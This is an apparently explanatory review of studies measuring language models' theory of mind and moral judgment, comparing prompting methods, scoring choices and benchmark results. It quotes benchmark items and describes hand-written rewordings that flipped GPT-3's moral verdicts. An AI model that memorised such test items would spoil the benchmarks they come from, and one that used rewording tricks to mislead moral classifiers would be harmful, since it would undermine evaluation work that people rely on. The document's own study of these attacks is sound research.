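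Saxena and colleagues compared three kinds of help on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B. One was the reminder from SimpleToM. Another was adding answered examples to the prompt, which for SimpleToM meant a single solved behavior question from the same family of stories.

The third was to train LoRA's added weights briefly on the same answered examples before each test question. If $s_c$ is the log probability that the model gives to the full text of option $c$, and $y$ is the correct option, then the training reduces

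$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_c e^{s_c}}$$

Suppose a model gives the correct option, "pay for the chips", a log probability of −6 and the other option, "report the moldy chips", −5. The correct option's share of their combined probability is then 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Three small training steps raise that share. The program then tests the model on the new question and resets the added weights, so nothing carries over to the next question.

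The table gives accuracy in percent on SimpleToM's behavior (B) and judgment (J) questions.

| Help | Qwen2.5-7B, B | Qwen2.5-7B, J | Llama-3.1-8B, B | Llama-3.1-8B, J | GPT-oss-20B, B | GPT-oss-20B, J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 74.0 | 28.9 | 26.2 | 69.6 | 3.1 |
| Reminder | 62.0 | 85.4 | 63.2 | 34.0 | 74.8 | 17.6 |
| Answered example | 60.5 | 45.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 | 73.4 | 26.8 |
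| Weight update | 55.0 | 74.5 | 37.1 | 26.4 | 71.4 | 5.3 |
| Reminder and weight update | 66.4 | 86.4 | 69.7 | 33.7 | 77.3 | 18.7 |

Llama's behavior score rose by 40.8 points with a reminder and a weight update together, and by 34.3 points with the reminder alone. Weight updates alone raised it much less. This is good evidence that Llama could use the belief when reminded of it, which supports the hypothesis of unused knowledge for behavior.

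The answered example, a solved behavior question, is weaker evidence. It raised all three behavior scores, but it also shows the model that the right choice is what an unaware person would do, which is true of every story in the set. The same example lowered Qwen's judgment score by 28.6 points and Llama's by 12.2. If it had taught these two models to consider what people know, their judgments should have improved too.

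GPT-oss answered every belief question correctly and almost every judgment question wrongly. It may have favored the negative option, which is always correct for belief questions and always wrong for judgment questions. GPT-oss also normally reasons in writing before it answers, but the test didn't allow this. None of the help raised its judgment score to the 50% expected from guessing. With an example from an unrelated family of stories, it scored 42.2%, which was higher than with an example from the same family.

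Saxena and colleagues used three other benchmarks as well. The figures here are overall accuracies, in percent.

| Benchmark and model | No help | Answered examples | Weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.5 | 60.4 | 40.5 |
| OpenToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 42.5 | 56.4 | 43.1 |
| OpenToM, GPT-oss-20B | 35.6 | 28.9 | 36.0 |
| Hi-ToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 60.6 | 40.7 |
| Hi-ToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4 | 60.3 | 54.4 |
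| Hi-ToM, GPT-oss-20B | 32.6 | 39.5 | 47.3 |
| DynToM, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| DynToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 32.6 | 20.7 |
| DynToM, GPT-oss-20B | 13.0 | 13.3 | 13.2 |

OpenToM asks about characters' attitudes and about what follows from what they know. In one story, Amir watches Diego move a scarf from a basket to a donation bin, and the model must decide whether Amir thinks the basket is now fuller or emptier. Hi-ToM asks about beliefs within beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks an object is. DynToM follows two characters through five scenes and asks how their beliefs, feelings or plans change.

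On OpenToM and Hi-ToM, answered examples helped Qwen and Llama far more than weight updates did, while GPT-oss did better with weight updates. The updates seem to have helped because they included answers. When Saxena and colleagues trained the same added weights on the stories alone, the scores barely changed. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that these gains don't prove the models already had the knowledge, because answers can teach a model something new or reveal facts that bear on the next question.

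DynToM gives some support to the hypothesis of missing ability. In one test, the researchers gave the models a table with the correct belief, feeling, plan and action for each scene. With the table, GPT-oss scored 14.5% overall, about the same as guessing, while Llama scored 22.0% and Qwen 42.2%. These models could not reliably describe how a belief had changed, even when they were given the belief at every stage. A better prompt might still help, since answered examples raised Llama's score well above what it got with the table.

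*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which linear probes on two 7-billion-parameter models could separately recover what a character believed and what was really true. As with the film-review probes, this shows that the information was present, but not that the models would use it to predict what someone does.

### Two sets of scores for the same models

Both studies tested two of the same models on the same 1,147 stories, but the models' scores without help differ greatly between the studies. Gu and colleagues had the models write "(A)" or "(B)". Saxena and colleagues instead took as each model's answer the option whose full text the model gave the higher probability.

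| Model and question | Written letter | Option probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, belief | 88.1 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, behavior | 38.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judgment | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, belief | 76.4 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, behavior | 25.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judgment | 23.4 | 74.0 |

Qwen judged about three quarters of the people unreasonable in one study and about three quarters reasonable in the other. The judgment question was the hardest for Qwen under the first study's method, but it was easier than the behavior question under the second's.

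The scoring method is an obvious possible explanation, but the studies also differed in other ways. Gu and colleagues' prompt ended with an instruction to reply with a letter, while Saxena and colleagues' ended with "Answer:". Gu and colleagues also used a "Turbo" version of Llama, which may not behave exactly like the standard one. The length of the options doesn't explain Llama's result. Saxena and colleagues added up the log probabilities of each option's tokens without correcting for length. This should favor "reasonable" over the longer "not reasonable", but Llama chose "reasonable" less often in their study.

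The two studies' results are much closer when the prompt includes a reminder. With one, Llama scored 59.8% on behavior and 27.2% on judgment in Gu and colleagues' study, and 63.2% and 34.0% in Saxena and colleagues'. The reminder seems to have lowered Llama's judgment score in one study and raised it in the other mainly because the scores without a reminder were so far apart. Saxena and colleagues' reminder prompt is based on the SimpleToM one, so prompt wording may account for much of the difference between the scores without a reminder.

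Both models scored higher on belief than on either applied question in both studies, so the method affects the size of the gap but not whether there is one. For Qwen, the belief score exceeded the average of the two applied scores by 52 points in Gu and colleagues' study and by 21 in Saxena and colleagues'.

### Newer models and deeper beliefs

Models from late 2025 still sometimes treated their own knowledge as the character's. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were better than other models at connecting what characters do with what they know, but worse than people. The other models tended to answer from facts without checking whether the character could have known them, the same mistake GPT-4o made with the snake. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 2,100 tokens of reasoning on one such question without improving its answer.

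*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that newer models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, also struggle when beliefs are nested deeply enough. It first shows that many existing questions are easier than they look. For example, "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four layers, but if all four people watched the cake's last move together, a reader only needs to know about that move to answer.

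Their measure counts how many different events a reader needs to answer a question. Suppose Amy and Ben both see a cake in the fridge, Ben leaves, and Amy then sees someone move it to the table. What Amy believes depends on the move, but what she thinks Ben believes depends on their both having seen the cake in the fridge. The question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is therefore has an effective order of 2. If Ben had stayed and Amy had seen him watching, the order would be 1.

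Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 four-layer questions had an effective order of 4. For 85% of the 120, the correct answer matched the object's real location or the answer to a question with fewer layers. Shortcuts may therefore explain some of the gains that Saxena and colleagues saw on Hi-ToM.

For a stricter test, You et al. wrote stories in which every layer depends on a different event. These are the models' accuracies, in percent, when they answered directly.

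| Model | One layer | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The questions with four or five layers are hard for people too. Human participants got about 9% of them right, although they could not reread the stories while answering, so these low scores are not evidence that the models lack ordinary human theory of mind. The test covers only what people believe, not what they will do, so it can't show whether the gap in SimpleToM has closed.

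The study also separates knowing the facts from using them. The researchers had each model read a story once and list every event, who saw it, and who knew that others had seen it. An ordinary computer program then worked out the answers from the list. On the versions written as narratives, GPT-6 Sol scored 42% on four-layer questions and 44% on five-layer ones when it reasoned step by step. When the program worked out the answers instead, the scores were 76% and 90%. GPT-6 Sol had evidently extracted most of the facts it needed, and its errors came largely from combining them. On one-layer questions, where there is little to combine, using the program lowered the score from 94% to 89%.

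## Moral judgment on tidy and cluttered cases

Judging whether someone acted well requires working out what that person believed and also noticing which facts are morally relevant, an ability called moral sensitivity. Most moral test cases require little of this ability because their writers have already left out the irrelevant facts. By 2022, models were matching people on these tidy cases. When one group of researchers added irrelevant details in 2025, several models did worse than people. A year later, the same group got a much more favorable result with newer models and a different measure.

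### A score above the human one

ETHICS is a benchmark of moral questions labeled by crowdworkers. *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, 2022) used its short common-sense cases. Each case is usually a single sentence in which a speaker describes an action, and the model must say whether the action was wrong.

The benchmark's creators had tested GPT-3 with 32 randomly chosen labelled cases in the prompt. Albrecht and colleagues instead favored cases that resembled the new one, a method they called SimPrompting. It has three steps:

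1. GPT-3 extracts the important words from the new case, such as "neighbor", "dog", "expired" and "meat".
2. A program draws 64 labelled cases from the training data, giving much more weight to those that contain the extracted words.
3. GPT-3 reads the 64 cases and gives a probability for each label on the new one. If it is unsure, the program draws more cases, asks again and averages the results.

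The benchmark's creators had reported 85.8% for the largest GPT-3. A newer version scored 92.5% with randomly chosen cases in the prompt and 94.5% with SimPrompting. Crowdworkers scored 93.7%. GPT-3 still scored 80.3% when Albrecht and colleagues assigned the labels in the prompt at random, so most of its ability did not come from those labels.

The lead over people was only 0.8 points, and the human score had a standard deviation of 0.6. Albrecht and colleagues used the crowdworkers' explanations of their answers to classify the human errors. They attributed 44% to different assumptions about the situation and 11% to clicking the wrong button, and classed only 10% as plainly wrong.

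With SimPrompting, 59% of GPT-3's errors were on cases where every crowdworker had agreed with the label. The model gave a 0.4% probability that packing a dog into a suitcase is wrong, and it classified hitting a piñata with a bat as wrong.

Albrecht and colleagues then reworded cases to make GPT-3 change a correct answer. This pair worked:

```
Original:  I poured the hot coffee into the cup.
Reworded:  I dumped the burning hot coffee into the cup.
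```

GPT-3 called the second action wrong, while all ten people who rated the pair accepted both actions. Gentle language had the opposite effect. When a drunk driver added that he had driven "extremely slowly and carefully", GPT-3 no longer called the drive wrong, although all ten raters still did.

Some of the rewordings also changed people's judgments. Across the 30 pairs that Albrecht and colleagues print, the average share of raters who agreed with the label fell from 95% to 83%. In one pair, adopting a cat from a shelter became wanting the cat and taking it, which sounds like theft, and agreement fell from 90% to 20%. Still, most raters agreed with the label in 28 of the 30 reworded cases, but GPT-3 got all 30 wrong.

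Errors were easy to find in a system that scored above people on average. Albrecht and colleagues wrote most of the rewordings by hand within minutes, without access to the model's internals. These examples are successful attacks, so they don't measure how often an ordinary rewording would mislead the model.

Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) found in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* that GPT-4 far outperformed earlier models. Adding similar examples still raised its score, as did explaining the context in which people had made the judgments. Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues gave GPT-4 their reworded cases in a follow-up, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*. It got most of them right but missed that moving a pen to a point one inch from the bridge of someone's nose means poking an eye.

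In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 with ten kinds of prompt. Each model scored between 92% and 96% on ETHICS with its best prompt. The researchers also wrote 200 pairs of cases that differ by a small edit, such as a negation or a change in who acts. Only half of the edits should change the verdict. With each model's steadiest prompt, excluding one that had done badly on the original cases, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points after the edits. The researchers did not select these edits for their ability to fool a model, so they are a better guide to ordinary variation than the 2022 attacks.

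The same four models did much worse on real dilemmas from a Reddit forum, where their best prompts scored 59% to 66%. Those posts are longer and messier than the ETHICS cases. But they also have five possible labels instead of two, and some are contentious, so the lower scores can't be attributed to clutter alone.

### A moral question in seven steps

People make exceptions to moral rules. Most would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go to the front of a queue, but not someone whose flight leaves in three hours. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) collects 148 cases of this kind from psychology experiments. They concern jumping a queue, damaging a neighbor's property, and a summer camp's ban on "cannonballing" into the pool. The correct answer to each is the one most participants gave.

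The plain prompt asked whether it was acceptable to break the rule. The longer version, called MoralCoT, follows a theory that people consider what a rule is for and who gains or loses from breaking it. It asks the model seven questions in turn, adding each answer to the prompt before the next question:

1. Does the action break a rule?
2. What is the rule for?
3. Whom does the action affect?
4. Who will be worse off, and by how much?
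5. Who will be better off, and by how much?
6. Do the benefits of breaking the rule outweigh the costs?
7. Considering all this, was the action OK?

The table shows the results for InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, averaged over four wordings of each prompt. Delphi++ is a model trained on more than 1.7 million moral judgments. The F1 score here is an average over the two answers, weighted by how common each is.

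| System | F1 | Accuracy | Share of errors that forbid an acceptable exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 46.0 | 60.8 | 100% |
| Delphi++ | 58.3 | 62.2 | 77% |
| InstructGPT, plain prompt | 53.9 | 64.4 | 99% |
| InstructGPT, seven steps | 64.5 | 66.1 | 67% |

F1 rose by 10.5 points, but accuracy rose by only 1.7, which is two or three cases out of 148. With the plain prompt, InstructGPT answered "no" to almost every case. The steps led it to allow more exceptions, including some that people rejected. Nearly all of the F1 gain came from the queue cases, where the score rose from 42.4 to 62.1, while the score on the property damage cases barely changed.

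InstructGPT was also poor at judging whether an action went against the purpose of a rule, which is one of the most important steps. In Jin and colleagues' test, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 37% for random answers. In one case, the camp has banned cannonballing so that splashes won't ruin the children's art, but rain has already ruined it. About 70% of people would allow the jump. Given the plain prompt, InstructGPT wrote that the art was already wet but still answered no, on the grounds that the child was breaking the rule.

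Like the prompts about awareness that helped models predict behavior, the seven questions point to what should decide a case without adding facts about it. The gain is therefore evidence of some ability to weigh costs and benefits when asked.

Extra steps don't always help newer models. Thomas and colleagues found that a few worked examples with brief reasoning, or a short plan before the answer, beat their two longest templates on all three sets of moral cases. One long template had the model correct its own answer, and the other had it work through a thought experiment. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the short prompts, because the worked examples came from the same datasets as the test cases and the program that searched the replies for a label was more likely to misread long replies. Neither long template was MoralCoT, so the result doesn't show that Jin and colleagues' questions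 would fail.

### Finding the facts that matter

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argued that verdicts on tidy cases reveal little about moral competence. A system could predict what people say about a case without reasoning well, just as a program that copied people's mistakes in arithmetic would not be good at arithmetic. They therefore asked for five things about each case:

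- up to five morally relevant features
- a weight for each feature, with the weights adding up to 100
- a reason why each feature matters
- a recommended action
- any further information that would help

Their first experiment used 12 cases from published research. One was the well-known Heinz dilemma, in which a man cannot afford the drug that would save his dying wife. Six language models each answered all 12 cases. Members of the public also covered all 12, with each person answering three. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a model, and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

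The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of pairwise contests. Each system $i$ gets a coefficient $\beta_i$, and the probability that system $i$ beats system $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Kilov and colleagues set the coefficient for the human answers to 0, so a model with a coefficient of 0 would win half of its contests against them. In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coefficient for finding relevant features was −0.35, so raters would prefer its list to the human one with a probability of 1/(1 + e^0.35), or about 41%.

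In the first experiment, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks. Four models were significantly better at finding relevant features. The models' advantage was smallest in giving reasons, where only GPT-4o did significantly better.

For the second experiment, the researchers took stories from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o edit them to remove morally loaded language and bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. A specialist in moral philosophy then chose 12 of the stories. In one, Ethan visits a family to see whether they can adopt a cat. The story mentions recent rain, a passing train and Ethan's height, and also that the three children are thin, wear clothes with holes and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him to keep what he saw to himself. The question is what else, if anything, he should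 do. A reader has to notice, without being told, that the children may need help.

This time, 586 people compared the answers. The table shows the coefficients for finding relevant features and, in brackets, the chance of beating the human answer.

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | no significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | no significant difference |
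| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than the public at naming further information. The models therefore fell short mainly on the tasks closest to moral sensitivity. Kilov and colleagues concluded that tests with tidy cases may substantially overestimate how well models reason about morality.

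### Differences between the two experiments

The conclusion is plausible, but the new cases differed from the published ones in subject and source as well as clutter. The published cases, or discussions of them, may also have been in the models' training data, which could have raised scores in the first experiment. Isolating the effect of clutter would have required a tidy and a cluttered version of the same case.

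Kilov and colleagues also selected the human answers. They collected four to six for each published case and entered only the best, favoring those that gave substantive features and persuasive reasons, but they used each model's first answer. They did this to make sure that the human answers contained the features under test. An average member of the public would probably have given worse answers than the ones selected.

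Both experiments selected answers this way, so selection alone doesn't explain why the models fell behind in the second, but a change in the quality of the selected answers could. New participants wrote the human answers to the new cases, and those 12 answers became the new zero point. If they were better than the first 12, every model's coefficient would fall even if the models had done equally well. In the second experiment, the researchers also added answers from professional philosophers, choosing the best of three for each case. Surprisingly, these did no better than the public's on any task, perhaps also because the public's answers were better this time.

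Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have responded to style as well as content. A consistent preference for the models' style could not have caused the reversal, because it would have helped the models in both experiments. But the two groups of raters may have had different tastes. Most raters in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while 73% in the second lived in the United Kingdom.

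The raters agreed with one another only modestly. On average, 73% of those who compared the same two answers chose the more popular one. If eight people chose at random, the larger side would contain 64% of them on average. Agreement was better than chance in both experiments, but many of the choices must have been close.

Some of the differences could also be due to chance. The second experiment compared seven systems with the public on five tasks, which makes 35 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would be significant even if there were no real differences. DeepSeek's small deficit could be one of these, although Claude's (p < 0.001) is unlikely to be. But Claude's result comes from a single answer to each of 12 cases, so a few weak answers could account for much of it.

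### The same cases with and without distractions

Later studies added irrelevant material to existing cases. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added distracting text and images to three moral benchmarks. They checked by hand that the distractions had no bearing on the moral questions, but warn that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. They did not vary the number, strength or position of the distractions.

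Shaw and colleagues' text distractions are 30 very short stories that people had rated as emotionally negative, neutral or positive. In a negative one, a drunk man who smells of sweat grabs the reader's sleeve at a train station. A positive one describes a couple's picnic under a linden tree.

Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reused these stories in a much larger test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They cite Shaw and colleagues' work and their own 2025 study as examples of pessimism about models, which they now attribute partly to inadequate methods. They also wanted to avoid human raters, who are expensive and increasingly use AI to do their survey work. An LLM judge would not have solved the problem, because it would need the ability the test was meant to measure.

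GPT-5.4 wrote the cases. They cover five kinds of moral concern, such as fairness and loyalty, in four settings, from personal relationships to dealings with outsiders. The researchers kept 1,000 cases after filtering. In one, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide the care of elderly relatives. Anika wants to hire an agency instead, because the ritual tends to push the same women into unpaid work. Her father thinks the ritual holds the family together.

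Each case had a clean version and versions with three kinds of distraction:

- one of Shaw and colleagues' emotional stories, placed before the case
- irrelevant details inside the case, such as a ticking clock and a spoon tapping a glass in the Patels' home
- an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot, placed before the case

Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed every morally relevant feature they could find. The idea was that a morally sensitive model should give much the same list with and without the distraction.

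### How similar two lists are

Two lists can express the same points in different words, so the researchers converted the text into vectors with an embedding model. They compared these by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each feature $a$ in list $A$, they took its closest match in list $B$, then averaged the results:

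$$\text{similarity}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\max_{b \in B}\,\cos(a, b)$$

They calculated this in both directions, because one list may contain a feature that the other lacks.

To set a threshold for low scores, the researchers compared each model's answers to 500 pairs of unrelated cases and took the average similarity. A score at or below that threshold would mean that two answers about the same case were no more alike than the model's answers about different cases were on average. The thresholds ranged from 0.57 for Gemma 4 to 0.69 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, with an average of 0.61 across models.

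With distractions, the models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, each at least about 0.16 above its threshold. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored near or below the threshold in several conditions, so the measure can detect severe failures. Kilov and colleagues concluded that the distractions left the content of the models' answers largely unchanged.

The number of features did change, and the difference from the clean version was statistically significant in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and distraction. The researchers think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items, but they acknowledge their measure may have missed real changes. With 1,000 cases, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, and they do not report how large the differences were.

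### Stable answers and correct ones

A model can score high and still leave out something important. Suppose it lists four features for the clean version of the Patel case: the relatives' need for care, the unpaid work that falls on women, the duty to family and the value of tradition. When the case includes a distraction, the model leaves out the unpaid work. These invented numbers are the closest match for each feature from the clean version.

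| Feature in the clean list | Closest match in the other list |
|---|---|
| Relatives' need for care | 0.90 |
| Unpaid work by women | 0.64 |
| Duty to family | 0.88 |
| Value of tradition | 0.86 |

The average is 0.82. In the other direction, the three remaining features all have good matches, and the average is 0.88. Both scores are far above the threshold, even though the model has left out Anika's main objection to the ritual.

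The threshold is also lenient because two answers about the same story will share a subject whatever their moral content. Comparing separate answers to the same clean case would be more informative. If those also scored about 0.85, the distractions would have had almost no effect, but if they scored 0.95, the distractions would have changed something. The researchers could have made this comparison because they collected three answers to each version, but they merged the three into one list and report only comparisons between versions. Merging also makes the lists look steadier than single answers would, since a feature that the model mentions in only one of the three answers counts as present.

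A list could be perfectly stable and still be wrong. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model that answered "fairness, harm and respect" to every case would be completely stable but have no moral sensitivity. The comparison between unrelated cases would expose such a model, because the threshold would rise to 1. A model that overlooked the unpaid work in both versions would also be stable. The researchers assume that the models do well on clean cases because earlier studies compared models with people on such cases, but nobody graded these models' answers to these 1,000 cases.

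The distractions may also have been easy to ignore. In the versions with an emotional story or an old conversation, the prompt asked for the morally relevant features "in the following story", which pointed the model to the relevant text. The cases also kept language that made the moral issue easy to spot. The researchers had asked GPT-5.4 for a clear moral conflict and, when choosing among its cases, favored those with the most strongly moral vocabulary. The Patel case ends by stating the choice between respecting family structures and revising inherited roles, and adding time pressure doesn't hide that choice. In the 2025 study, by contrast, the editing was meant to remove such language, so that a reader of Ethan's story had to notice without help that the children mattered.

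A few of the added details may be relevant. The cluttered version of the Patel case makes Anika a nurse, which could affect what her family expects of her and how well she can judge the relatives' needs. Two experts reviewed 30 of the altered cases and agreed almost completely that the additions didn't matter, but if some did, a sensitive model should have changed its answer.

The two studies by Kilov and colleagues therefore don't measure the same thing.

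| | 2025 study, new cases | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 12, with moral language removed | 1,000, with strong moral language |
| Models | six, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet | eight, including Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Answers | one list of up to five features | three lists of any length, merged |
| Standard | a selected human answer | the model's own answer to the clean case |
| Measure | choices by human raters | similarity of meaning |

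Newer models may well be better at finding what matters, especially since all eight reasoned at a high setting before answering. But the older models might also have passed the 2026 test, and the newer ones might still do worse than people on Ethan's story. Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet through the 1,000 cases would show whether the new measure alone produces a favorable result. To find out whether the models have improved, people could compare Claude Opus 4.6's answers on the 12 cluttered cases with the original human answers.
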